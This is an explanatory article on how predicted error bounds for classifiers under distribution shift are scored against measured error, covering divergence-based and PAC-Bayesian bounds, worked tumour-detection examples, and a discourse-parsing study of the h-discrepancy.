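# Judging whether predicted error bounds are informative: how bounds compare with measured error under distribution shift

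## What an error bound promises and how its usefulness is scored

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, and its error is the share of inputs it sorts wrongly. Developers normally estimate this error by holding back some labelled examples from training and counting the mistakes on them. The result is a reasonable estimate for new data of the same kind, but it can be inaccurate when the new data come from another place, period or instrument, which is called distribution shift. If the new data also lack labels, developers can't count the mistakes on them. Several methods instead use the labelled training data, the unlabelled new inputs and the model to compute either an upper bound on the error or a best estimate of it. Researchers test these methods on labelled data by hiding the labels, computing the bound or estimate, and then using the labels to measure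 the actual error and compare the two.

The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) includes a tumour detection task, in which a model must tell whether a small image patch from a microscope slide of a lymph node contains tumour. The patches come from five hospitals, which collect and process their slides differently, and this can lower a model's accuracy at a new site. In the version that *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes, the training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals, and the test set has 85,054 patches from a different one. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a tumour classifier whose error was 3.4% on held-back patches from its training hospitals, but 21.3% and 32.7% on patches from two hospitals that had supplied no training data. A hospital that had scans but no pathologist's annotations would not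 see this increase in error.

### Bounds, estimates and slack

The training hospitals are the *source*, the distribution on which the model learned. Each new hospital is a *target*, a different distribution on which the model is used. A source and a target form a *source-target pair*. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train on hospitals 1 to 3 and test on hospitals 4 and 5, so a single tumour model gives them two shifted pairs. The shift can be in the inputs (a different stain or scanner), in the labels (more tumours among the patients) or in the relation between them (a pathologist with different criteria).

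An *error bound* is a number that the target error should not exceed, under stated assumptions. Most bounds also allow themselves a small failure probability, delta, because they rest on finite samples and a sample can be unlucky. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the standard form of such guarantees, in which the claim holds with probability at least 1 − delta over the random draw of the sample. For a bound B on the target error it reads:

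Pr[target error ≤ B] ≥ 1 − delta, provided the assumptions hold.

With delta at 1%, a bound whose assumptions are true fails on at most 1% of sample draws. If the assumptions are false, that guarantee no longer applies, and collecting more data does not restore it. An *error estimate* is a best guess at the error, with no guarantee that it is above or below the true value.

Both are judged against the *measured error*, the share of wrong predictions on a labelled target sample, which is itself a noisy estimate of the true error. If the true error is 30% and the sample has 68 examples, the standard error is about 5.6 percentage points; with 85,054 independent examples it would be under 0.2 points. The 85,054 hospital patches come from only ten slides, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty there is larger. When the measured error on a small test set exceeds a bound by one point,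 the true error may still be within the bound.

A bound is *valid* for a pair if it is at least as large as the measured error, and its *slack* is the bound minus the measured error. At the hospital where the tumour classifier errs on 32.7% of patches, a bound of 40% is valid with 7.3 points of slack. A bound of 25% has −7.7 points of slack, so it is a *violation*.

A bound can be valid without being informative. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022) gives the example of a bound equal to 2, meaning an error of at most 200%, and calls it "useless but valid". *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the similar example of a guarantee that a network will misread fewer than 500% of handwritten digits. Real formulas produce such figures because a typical bound adds the error on known data to a penalty for the model's complexity,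 and the sum can exceed 100%. Bounds for shifted data add a further term for the shift.

Such a bound is called *vacuous*, a word used in a strict and a looser sense. In the strict sense, which *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) adopts, a bound is vacuous if it is at or above 100% error, because it then excludes nothing. In the looser sense, which Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, a bound is vacuous if it is no better than random guessing, which gives an error of 1 − 1/K among K equally likely classes. The two senses almost coincide for a language model choosing among thousands of possible next tokens, but they differ widely for the tumour task. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing errs 50% of the time, and a bound of 60% is vacuous only in the looser sense.

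Both senses of "vacuous" are reasonable. A hospital would gain little from learning that its classifier errs on at most 60% of patches. But under distribution shift, a model can do worse than guessing if a cue that signalled tumour at the old hospitals signals healthy tissue at the new one. A 60% bound rules out the worst of these failures. From here on, "vacuous" has the strict sense unless the text says otherwise.

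### Why every bound needs an assumption

Without an assumption relating the new hospital's labels to the old hospitals' labels, the model's predictions on the new hospital's patches could all be right or all be wrong. The available data, including the new images and the old labels, are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only those data returns the same number in both. An error bound must therefore be 100% to be valid in both cases, and any estimate of the error is off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

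*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a sharper version, which implies that estimating an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Suppose we know the source distribution exactly, including labels, and the exact distribution of target inputs. We can then determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy if and only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possibility for how target labels depend on target inputs. Knowing that dependence lets us compute any classifier's error. If more than one possibility remains, we can take two labellings that fit everything known but disagree somewhere about how likely class 1 is. We can then build a classifier that answers 0 wherever the first labelling makes class 1 more likely than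 the second does, and 1 wherever it makes class 1 less likely. This classifier has a higher error under the first labelling than under the second, so the available data cannot determine its accuracy.

Collecting more unlabelled scans does not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point for a related problem, constructing sets of candidate labels. Extra target inputs pin down the input distribution more precisely, but they cannot show which of the compatible labellings produced the data. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a small example in the plane, where either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate might be reliable in the target, and no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data is enough to tell which.

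Two standard assumptions limit how the target distribution can differ from the source. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Under *label shift*, the class proportions change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Garg and colleagues show that either assumption makes the target error computable in principle. The calculation weights each source mistake by the ratio of target to source frequency, using the frequency of its input under covariate shift and of its true class under label shift.

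The two can give different answers from the same data. Suppose a model uses a single feature, whether a patch looks dark, and reports tumour whenever it does. At the source hospitals, half the patches contain tumour, and 90% of tumour patches and 30% of healthy patches look dark. The model therefore misses 10% of tumour patches and raises a false alarm on 30% of healthy ones, for a source error of 20%. At the new hospital, 78% of patches look dark, compared with 60% at the source hospitals.

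- If this is covariate shift, a dark patch is still healthy one time in four and a pale patch still contains tumour one time in eight. The error is 0.78 × 0.25 + 0.22 × 0.125, or about 22%.
- If it is label shift, 78% dark patches imply that 80% of all patches contain tumour. The error is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.30, or 14%.

So the error has gone up or down, and we can't tell which from the scans. Without any assumptions, it could be anything from 0 to 100%. Garg and colleagues make the same argument with two overlapping bell curves. Their claim that the two errors differ for every classifier is too strong, because the errors are equal in their own set-up if the two source classes are equally common and the model splits them at the midpoint. The conclusion still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

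Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. The covariate-shift method requires that every kind of input found in the target also occurs in the source, and a new scanner may produce inputs that the source lacks. Redko and colleagues list five impossibility results for learning with unlabelled target data, and covariate shift is among the conditions considered in all five.

Rosenfeld and Garg accept that bounding error under shift is "fundamentally impossible without assumptions", so they ask which labellings are plausible. In one two-class example, the worst-case boundary flips every target label, so the model's accuracy is zero and a vacuous bound is correct. But they argue that real labels are not chosen to defeat a particular model, and that real test accuracy is never exactly zero. In a second example, a simple boundary also gives the model zero accuracy, and there they want a bound of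 100%. A vacuous bound is therefore not always a fault in the method, because sometimes the data cannot rule out total failure.

The impossibility result also explains why a proven bound still needs empirical testing. The proof applies only if its assumption holds, and for a new target the user generally cannot check the assumption without the missing labels. Comparing predictions with measured errors on pairs whose labels exist gives inductive evidence about how often the assumption, or something close enough to it, holds in practice. Rosenfeld and Garg observe that anyone who relies on a method because it worked in past experiments is implicitly assuming that whatever made it work will also hold for the next shift.

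### The plot and the three scores

The usual display is a scatter plot of predicted error against measured error. Each point represents one trained model on one source-target pair, and a diagonal line marks perfect prediction. With predicted error on the vertical axis, valid bounds lie on or above the diagonal, violations lie below it, and the vertical distance to the line is the slack. A method that always returns 100% produces a flat line along the top. Points from a good estimator form a narrow band around the diagonal, or just above it for a good bound.

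Many papers plot accuracy instead of error. An upper bound on error gives a lower bound on accuracy, so the valid points are those where predicted accuracy is lower than true accuracy. Papers also differ in what each point represents. Garg and colleagues keep one network architecture fixed in a plot and use a different target dataset for each point, whereas Rosenfeld and Garg mix datasets and training methods. A tight band in the first kind of plot is evidence about one kind of model under many shifts, and it may reveal little about other models.

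Three scores boil the plot down to numbers. Write b for the prediction on a pair and e for the measured error.

- *Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average of |b − e| over all points. A prediction ten points too high and one ten points too low count the same.
- The *validity rate* is the share of points with b ≥ e. Many papers call it coverage. One minus the validity rate is the *violation rate*.
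- The *average overestimation of accuracy* is the average of e − b over the violations only. It measures how far a bound falls short when it fails.

Garg and colleagues offer an estimate rather than a bound, and they report MAE alongside their scatter plots. Rosenfeld and Garg aim for a bound and report all three scores, as does *ODD* (2025), a later paper on a related bound. The other two scores matter because MAE doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. This distinction matters in practice because, as Rosenfeld and Garg write, deploying a model on an optimistic forecast "can be costly or catastrophic".

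The overestimation score can mislead readers of results tables. It averages only over violations, so a method can improve on every pair and still score worse. For example, a method that falls short by 2, 3, 7 and 15 points on four pairs has an average shortfall of 6.75. If the two smallest shortfalls are eliminated and the others stay the same, the average over the remaining violations rises to 11. Multiplying the score by the violation rate fixes this, because the product is the average shortfall over all pairs, which falls when any shortfall shrinks and the others don't grow.

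### Five pairs and three methods

An invented example shows how the scores pull apart. Five pairs have measured errors from 10% to 60%, and three methods predict them.

| | Measured error | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 10% | 100% | 12% | 25% |
| Pair 2 | 20% | 100% | 18% | 35% |
| Pair 3 | 30% | 100% | 27% | 42% |
| Pair 4 | 40% | 100% | 33% | 58% |
| Pair 5 | 60% | 100% | 45% | 75% |
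| MAE (points) | | 68 | 5.8 | 15 |
| Validity rate | | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Average overestimation among violations (points) | | no violations | 6.75 | no violations |

Method A's bound holds on every pair but is uninformative, because its mean slack is 68 points and it is the same for the best pair as for the worst. Method B's bounds are close to the measured error, with an MAE of 5.8 points, but they hold on only one pair in five. Their shortfall grows from 2 points on the second pair to 15 on the last, and they underestimate error most where the model is worst. Method C's bounds hold on every pair, with a mean slack of 15 points.

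The methods rank B, C, A from best to worst by MAE. A and C tie for first by validity rate, with B last, and the overestimation score gives the same ranking. MAE and validity together show that C is better than A, since both are always valid and C's bounds are much tighter, but they don't show whether B or C is better.

A bound can be valid and non-vacuous and still be uninformative. A method that returned 60% for every pair would be valid on all five, with a mean slack of 28 points, but it would not show which target has the highest error. Method B's predictions do show this, because they rise with the measured error. Adding 15 points to each of them would make all five valid and give a better bound than Method C's, with an MAE of 10 points against 15. However, choosing that correction requires the labels, because 15 points is the size of B's largest underestimate.

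The usefulness of a predicted error bound depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a user deploys a model whenever its predicted error is at most 40%. With Method B, the user makes all five decisions correctly despite the method's four violations. With Method C, the user wrongly rejects the models with measured errors of 30% and 40%. If the limit is 50% instead, Method B leads the user to deploy every model, including the one with a measured error of 60%. Method C leads the user to reject that model, but also the one with a measured error of 40%. With Method A, the user rejects every model at either limit.

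A penalty for optimism makes the trade-off explicit. Let each point by which a prediction exceeds the measured error add 1 to the penalty, and each point by which it falls short add k. Method A's average penalty is 68 and C's is 15, whatever the value of k. Method B overshoots by 2 points in total and falls short by 27, so its average penalty is (2 + 27k)/5. At k = 1 this equals the MAE, and B's penalty is by far the lowest. Once k passes about 2.7, C's is the lowest. Beyond about 12.5, B's is higher than even A's, and a user who cannot use C would do better to assume, as A does, that the model is always wrong.

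## Bounds built on the divergence between source and target

The classical error bounds for shifted data start from a model's error on the source and add a penalty for the distance between source and target. Researchers call this subject domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard version, building on their earlier *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. Leaving aside a term for finite samples, it reads:

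target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + lambda

The divergence measures how much the source and target input distributions differ in ways that classifiers of a given type can detect. Lambda is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of that type can achieve.

### From total variation to the H-divergence

Ben-David and colleagues treat two-class problems and begin with a cruder bound:

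target error ≤ source error + variation divergence + labelling difference

The variation divergence is twice the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any set of inputs. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that do not overlap, and half of it is the total variation distance. The labelling difference is the rate at which the source and target labelling rules disagree. Moving from source to target can raise the probability of any set of inputs, including the set a model gets wrong, by at most that largest difference. Any further rise in error must come from labels that changed.

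This bound has two faults. The first is that nobody can estimate the variation divergence accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. If two samples of 1,000 tumour patches from the same hospital have no image in common, the images in the first sample make up 100% of that sample and 0% of the other. The naive estimate of the divergence is then 2, although the true value is 0. The second fault is that the measure is too strict. If a new scanner leaves a mark in the corner of every image, the true variation divergence is 2 even if the model ignores the corner. *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a New Divergence Measure* (2014) addresses the estimation problem with a divergence that analysts can estimate without a parametric model of the data.

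Ben-David and colleagues instead compare only the sets that a classifier could pick out. Let H be a class of classifiers, for example all linear classifiers on a fixed list of features, or all settings of the weights in one network. The *H-divergence* is

d_H = 2 × the largest value, over all h in H, of |Pr_source[h(x) = 1] − Pr_target[h(x) = 1]|

This divergence is never larger than the variation divergence. Samples are enough to estimate it if H has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way.

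The error bound needs a variant of this measure. A model's mistakes are the inputs on which it differs from the true labels, and H may contain no classifier that picks out exactly those inputs. The proof therefore lets a good classifier stand in for the labels and follows the disagreements between pairs of classifiers. The *HΔH-divergence* is

d_HΔH = 2 × the largest value, over all h and h′ in H, of |Pr_source[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_target[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|

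Call the best joint classifier h*. The proof then takes three steps:

1. On the target, the model errs only where h* errs or where the model and h* disagree. Its target error is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of the divergence, the model and h* disagree on the target at most ½ d_HΔH more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them errs, so their source disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors.

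The bound on the model's target error is the sum of its source error, half the divergence, and lambda, which is the sum of h*'s source and target errors. Suppose the model errs on 5% of source patches, while h* errs on 2% of source patches and 4% of target patches. The model and h* then disagree on at most 5% + 2% = 7% of source patches. If half the divergence is 10 percentage points, they disagree on at most 17% of target patches, and the model's target error is at most 17% + 4% = 21%.

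### Why the bound is loose

The divergence is a worst case over every pair of classifiers in H, although the user has only one model. A pair that no training run would produce can determine its value. Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022) point out in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* that the divergence is therefore the same for a randomly initialised network and a carefully trained one.

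The allowance for finite samples has to cover the whole class too. With m unlabelled inputs from each side and a VC dimension of v, Ben-David and colleagues add

4 × √((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/delta)) / m)

The paper's experiments use linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and at least 5,000 unlabelled documents per domain. At 5,000 documents and a delta of 5%, the formula gives about 9.7, or an error of 970%. Reducing this to ten percentage points would require nearly 100 million documents from each domain. The problem is worse for neural networks, because their VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights.

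Even with unlimited data, the divergence is close to its maximum whenever source and target are easy to tell apart. If H includes a classifier that always answers 0, the disagreements between pairs of classifiers include every set of inputs that a single classifier in H can pick out. One classifier that recognises the new hospital's stain then raises half the divergence to 1, and the bound to 100% or more, whether or not the stain affects the model's predictions.

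Computing lambda requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate it would not need to adapt a source classifier. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, add that upper-bounding lambda is equivalent to the problem the user set out to solve. Most users assume that lambda is small.

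Lambda can't simply be dropped either. Redko and colleagues hold that a meaningful bound must reflect the difference between the labelling functions as well as the difference between the inputs. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows that lambda can be replaced. It appears in the bound because h* stands in for the labels, and using the two true labelling functions instead gives a bound with a "cross-domain error" in its place. This is the smaller of two errors, that of the source's function on the target and that of the target's function on the source. Computing either one requires the target's labelling function, which the user doesn't know.

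A richer class H is more likely to contain a classifier that suits both domains, which lowers lambda, but also more likely to contain one that separates them, which raises the divergence. At the extreme, a class that can memorise any labelling of the two samples has a lambda of zero on those samples. It also contains two classifiers that disagree on every source input and on no target input, so half the measured divergence is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

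### A worked example with the proxy A-distance

Finding the largest gap over all classifiers in H is computationally intractable for most useful classes. Researchers instead train a *domain classifier* to tell source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of unlabelled inputs from each. Ben-David and colleagues show that if H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, the measured H-divergence is 2 × (1 − 2e), where e is the lowest error that any classifier in H achieves on this task. Replacing e with the trained classifier's error gives the *proxy A-distance* ("A-distance" is an older name for this kind of divergence). The bound uses half of this distance, which is 1 − 2e with this new e.

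Suppose the tumour model errs on 5% of source patches, and a domain classifier assigns patches to the wrong group of hospitals 2% of the time. The divergence term is 1 − 2(0.02) = 0.96, and adding the source error gives 1.01, so the bound exceeds 100% even before lambda and the finite-sample term are added. The table shows how the sum changes with the domain classifier's error rate when both of those terms are set to zero.

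| Domain classifier's error | Divergence term | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 5% |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 55% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 85% |
| 2% | 0.96 | 101% |

The bound is 25% only if the domain classifier is wrong on two patches in five. Patches from different scanners and staining procedures are unlikely to be that hard to tell apart.

If the proxy is wrong, it is too low, because the trained domain classifier may not be the best one in H and because, as Ben-David and colleagues note, the H-divergence is no larger than the HΔH-divergence that the proof requires. If the sum exceeds 100%, the real bound is therefore uninformative, since it is at least as high. A sum of 25% is not a valid bound, because a better domain classifier or an untested pair of classifiers might raise it.

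### What happened when researchers computed the bounds

Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 domain adaptation bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed the whole bound, although some had computed parts of it. By their count, 22 of the 25 bounds contain a term that cannot be estimated without target labels, even under favourable assumptions such as covariate shift with full overlap.

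Ben-David and colleagues plotted an approximation to one of their bounds beside measured error, for classifiers that label Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The target was reviews of clothing, and the sources were reviews of other products, such as books and DVDs. They ignored lambda, which they judged negligible for this task, and left out the finite-sample allowance for the divergence. Even so, the distance term alone was "well above 1/2" for books and for DVDs, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing. They wrote that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical results, and that the plotted values were not meant as stand-ins for the true error.

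Later work tried to avoid taking the worst case over classifiers by using *PAC-Bayesian* bounds. These apply to a randomised classifier, which draws its weights from a probability distribution called the posterior each time it makes a prediction. The allowance for finite samples then depends on the KL divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from a prior distribution fixed without the data used to evaluate the bound. If the two are close, the divergence adds little to the bound, however large the class of classifiers.

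*PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) uses this framework for two-class problems and replaces the worst pair of classifiers with an average pair. Draw two classifiers from the posterior. If they disagree on an input, exactly one of them is wrong, and if they agree, both are right or both are wrong. The average error is therefore half the rate of disagreement plus the rate at which both err together, and this gives an exact identity:

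target error = source error + ½ × change in disagreement + change in joint error

The bound takes the absolute value of each change and adds an allowance for finite samples. Disagreement can be measured from unlabelled inputs, but measuring joint error on the target again requires labels. Suppose disagreement rises from 4% on the source to 10% on the target, while joint error rises from 3% to 16%. The error then rises from 5% to 21%. Of the 16 added points, 3 come from the rise in disagreement and 13 from the rise in joint error, which the user can't measure without target labels.

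Breitholtz and Johansson computed this bound and three other PAC-Bayesian bounds on a handwritten-digit task and a chest X-ray task. They built both tasks so that covariate shift held and every kind of target input also occurred in the source. They also used target labels to compute the joint-error term. With ordinary priors, all four bounds were vacuous on both tasks, mainly because of the allowance for finite samples. Priors trained on part of the data brought some of the bounds below 100%, but the unobservable joint-error term could then become the largest part of the bound. One of the three other bounds measures the shift by a distance between the raw images. That distance dominated the bound early in training, and training could not reduce it because it doesn't depend on the model.

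Sicilia and colleagues carried out the largest study of the separate terms, with more than 12,000 trained models. They had to derive a new bound first, because the identity above fails with more than two classes, where two classifiers can disagree and both be wrong. Theirs returns to the proof by way of a joint classifier:

target error ≤ source error + divergence + lambda + √((KL + ln √(4m) − ln delta) / (2m))

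Here m is the number of target examples, and the divergence runs from 0 to 1 because its definition omits the factor of 2. The source error, the divergence and lambda are all defined on the samples, not the underlying distributions. The divergence can be the HΔH version or one that fixes the model under test as one member of each pair of models. Later studies develop the second version.

Their data came from five groups: digits, two collections of object pictures in different styles (PACS and Office-Home), Amazon reviews, and texts in which a model must identify how one statement relates to the next. Within each group, they trained on one dataset or several pooled datasets and tested on another. They also split every dataset in half and paired the halves to include cases with almost no shift. For the digits, they added noise, rotations and transfers to random data. They had target labels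 throughout, so they could measure terms that a user would have to assume.

Lambda was close to zero for most pairs. This is the best available support for the usual assumption that lambda is small, but it is weaker than it looks, because Sicilia and colleagues trained a classifier on the source and target samples together and measured its error on those same samples. Memorisation would also produce a low figure. When they estimated lambda for the underlying distributions, using held-out data and a margin for sampling error, the upper bounds were spread out and many were large. They attribute this to also having to show that the joint classifier generalises.

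Another term in their analysis was reliably small. Averaging the divergence over a randomised classifier would require training a new network for each of many draws, so they use one representative network instead. This introduces a "flatness" term, the difference between that network's error and the randomised classifier's average error, summed over source and target. Across more than 4,000 experiments, the term had a mean of 0.007 (0.7 percentage points) and a standard deviation of 0.01.

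Sicilia and colleagues use a KL divergence of 46,000 as an example when explaining how they trained randomised classifiers on digits, and they capped the samples in that experiment at 5,000 images. With those two figures, the bound's allowance for finite samples is about 2.1, or 210%. If the example is close to typical, the bound is vacuous in that experiment whatever the other terms are. In their main results, they do not compare the total bound with measured target error.

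To test whether the divergence orders transfers correctly, they computed its rank correlation with the absolute difference between source and target error. This correlation is 1 if a larger divergence always goes with a larger difference and 0 if the two orderings are unrelated.

| | All data | Digits | Discourse | PACS and Office-Home | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HΔH-divergence | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.41 | −0.05 |
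| Divergence for the tested model | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

A statistic that other researchers had designed to detect shift reached 0.29 on all the data. So the divergences carry some information about how much the error changes, but the amount varies widely between groups of data. Fixing the tested model helped on reviews and hurt on object pictures.

### Uses for a bound above 100%

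Most people who derive these bounds do not intend them as guarantees. Breitholtz and Johansson observe that papers typically use them to guide training or design algorithms. Even a vacuous bound can in principle do that well, provided it exceeds the error by roughly the same amount for every option being compared. If that amount is always 90 points, the option with the lowest bound also has the lowest error.

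Experiments on Amazon reviews give some support to the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. The bound predicts the best weight to give each group in training when a user has a few labelled target reviews and many source reviews. With a VC dimension of 1,601 and a distance of 0.715, for instance, it implies that a user with more than 1,601/0.715², or about 3,130, labelled target reviews should ignore the source. The measured error curves had much the same shape as the bound's curves, and the weight that minimised the bound also gave low error in each case plotted. More distant sources gave higher target error, as the bound predicts. The experiments covered only one target, one kind of text and linear classifiers.

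For neural networks, the evidence is less favourable. The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a popular training method, is designed to shrink the bound by learning internal features that look the same on source and target. This lowers the divergence, but it can raise lambda without the user noticing. Suppose half the source patches and 80% of the target patches contain tumour. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them reports tumour equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source reports tumour in half the target patches, so it is wrong on at least 30% of them. For any classifier using these features, the source and target errors add up to at least 0.30, so lambda is at least 0.30 even though the divergence is zero.

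Sicilia and colleagues tested DANN on the digits because class proportions differ between those datasets. DANN lowered the source-target divergence for the tested model, but by less than they had expected. Lambda was more reliably small for models with a high KL divergence, but DANN reduced the source-target divergence less for those models. They conclude that lowering the source-target divergence and keeping lambda small may be competing objectives. A high KL divergence also increases the allowance for finite samples.

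Breitholtz and Johansson found that the bounds did not help in deciding when to stop training. The bounds and the target error were lowest at different points in training, because the KL divergence kept growing as the weights moved away from the prior. The bounds might help in choosing a model, since they tended to be lower for architectures that performed better, but Breitholtz and Johansson compared only three architectures and call this result inconclusive.

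Ranking targets by divergence has the broadest support, with overall correlations of 0.54 and 0.58, but the results on reviews are mixed. Ben-David and colleagues report that a distance from a linear domain classifier tracks the loss from transfer between product categories. On a similar set of categories, Sicilia and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 for their approximation to the HΔH-divergence. The two studies approximate different divergences and use different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a user can't assume that any given version will rank targets correctly. A ranking by divergence also misses any change that affects only the labels, so a hospital that differs only in its pathologists' definition of tumour would rank as the safest target.

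## The discourse-parsing study of 2,400 transfers

A divergence might rank transfers more reliably if it depended on the model being tested. Atwell, Sicilia and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on text classifiers in *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing*, using more than 2,400 combinations of training data, new data and model. The paper appeared in May, two months before the same four researchers released their study of 12,000 models.

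Discourse parsing means labelling how one stretch of text relates to the next. In an example from Atwell and colleagues, the earnings picture is described as confusing in one clause and the forces shaping the industry as clearer in the next, so the correct label is "Contrast". The task is hard, and a comparable earlier classifier got about 38% of its labels wrong. Labelled datasets are small and the most widely used ones contain only news, so developers often have to apply a classifier to kinds of text absent from its training data.

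### The error-gap and the h-discrepancy

Atwell and colleagues want to predict the *error-gap*:

error-gap = |error on the source sample − error on the target|

A classifier that errs on 5% of the source sample and 45% of the target has an error-gap of 40 percentage points. The classifier was trained on the source sample, so the gap includes ordinary overfitting as well as the effect of the shift. The gap can be large even when the source and target are random halves of one dataset.

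Atwell and colleagues argue that a visible shift in the inputs is a poor guide to this gap, and illustrate this with two drawings. In the first, the target points all lie above the source points, but the classifier's boundary still separates the classes. In the second, the source and target points lie in the same places, but the labels have changed, so every prediction on the target is wrong.

They therefore use a statistic that involves the classifier, which they call the *h-discrepancy*. For a classifier h and a class of classifiers H, it is

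D = the largest value, over all g in H, of |Pr_source[g(x) ≠ h(x)] − Pr_target[g(x) ≠ h(x)]|

This is half the HΔH-divergence with one member of each pair fixed at the model under test. It can't be larger than the full version, because the search covers fewer pairs.

The h-discrepancy generalises the *source-guided discrepancy* of Kuroki, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on Source-guided Discrepancy*, which fixes h at the best classifier for the source. With two classes, they approximate it in three steps:

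1. Train a classifier h on the labelled source data.
2. Discard the true labels. Give each source input the label that h predicts, and each target input the opposite label.
3. Train a second classifier g, the *critic*, on these new labels, with equal total weight on the two samples. The discrepancy is 1 minus the sum of the critic's error rates on them.

Suppose the critic disagrees with h on 8% of source inputs and 70% of target inputs. The discrepancy is the difference, 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62. It also equals 1 minus the sum of the critic's failure rates, which are 0.08 for disagreeing with h on the source and 0.30 for agreeing with it on the target.

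Kuroki and colleagues give a small two-dimensional example with two possible sources for one target. A linear classifier trained on the first source made no errors on the target, while one trained on the second had an error of 49%. The source-guided discrepancy was 0.27 for the first source and 0.49 for the second, which correctly ranks the first as better. The H-divergence, without its factor of 2, was 0.69 for the first and 0.49 for the second, which reverses the ranking. The first source was easy to distinguish from the target, but the shift ran parallel to the boundary between the classes, so it caused no errors. The discrepancy was still too high for the first source, whose classes barely overlap and whose true error gap was about zero.

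In a second experiment, they ranked five clean and five noisy sets of digit images as sources for another digit dataset. The H-divergence was 1 for every source, so it could not rank them. The source-guided discrepancy separated clean from noisy sources better as the sample size grew.

With more than two classes, a critic can disagree with h by predicting any of several labels, so Atwell and colleagues train it to predict h's second most likely label. They also recommend repeating the calculation with source and target swapped and keeping the larger value, because the two values can differ when there are more than two classes. As with the proxy A-distance, imperfect training can still make the computed value too low. Rosenfeld and Garg later argued that some earlier methods trained their critics with sub-optimal loss functions.

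### What a small h-discrepancy guarantees

Atwell and colleagues prove a theorem about the bias of D as an estimator of the error-gap. It holds for any fixed source sample, with averages taken over random target samples:

−average lambda ≤ average D − error-gap ≤ average D

Here lambda is measured on the two samples, not the underlying distributions. The right-hand inequality is true simply because the error-gap can't be negative. The left-hand one rearranges to

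error-gap ≤ average D + average lambda

The proof follows the three steps of the classical bound, with D in place of the worst case over all pairs. Another step replaces the target distribution with a sample, which can only raise the average of an absolute difference. The theorem is stated for two labels, but these steps don't depend on the number of labels.

If D averages 6 points and lambda averages 2, the error-gap is at most 8 points. If D averages 60 points, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 62. A small D can therefore justify using the classifier on the target if lambda is also small, but a large D does not show that the classifier will fail. Atwell and colleagues call the statistic conservative for this reason.

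The condition on lambda matters. In their second drawing, only the labels change, so the critic receives the same inputs from both sides and D is close to zero, although the error-gap is 100 points. Any classifier that fits the source there fails on the target, so lambda is about 1. The h-discrepancy therefore also fails in the case they use against measures of input shift.

They expect lambda to be small when source and target share an annotation scheme, and they argue that even different schemes should not be a serious obstacle, because neural networks can fit random labels. But if the class of networks is that flexible, some critic in it brings D to 1, which makes both this bound and the classical one vacuous. The computed value is lower in practice because ordinary training doesn't find such a critic. D is therefore useful only if the search for a critic falls short of the maximum in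 D's definition.

The theorem also has no delta, the term for the probability that a bound fails. It concerns the average of D over many target samples, whereas a user has one sample and one trained critic. A small D computed from these is encouraging evidence, but the theorem does not make it a guarantee for that transfer.

### Six datasets and their halves

The six datasets use two annotation schemes. Four follow the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) and use the labels expansion, contingency, comparison and temporal. These are PDTB 2.0 and 3.0, which consist of Wall Street Journal articles; BioDRB, a biomedical collection; and TED-MDB, a collection of TED talks. The other two use the labels of the RST Discourse Treebank (RST-DT). They are RST-DT itself, also from the Wall Street Journal, and GUM, which covers eight genres, including fiction, Reddit posts and how-to guides.

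Atwell and colleagues split each dataset randomly in half, using three random seeds. Each half of PDTB 2.0 has about 5,000 examples. Within the PDTB scheme, they train a classifier on one half and test it on another, from either the same dataset or a different one. For example, they might train on half of the TED talks and test on half of the biomedical texts. For RST-DT, they train on one half and test on the other. For GUM, they train on seven genres together and test on the eighth. They never transfer between the PDTB and RST schemes.

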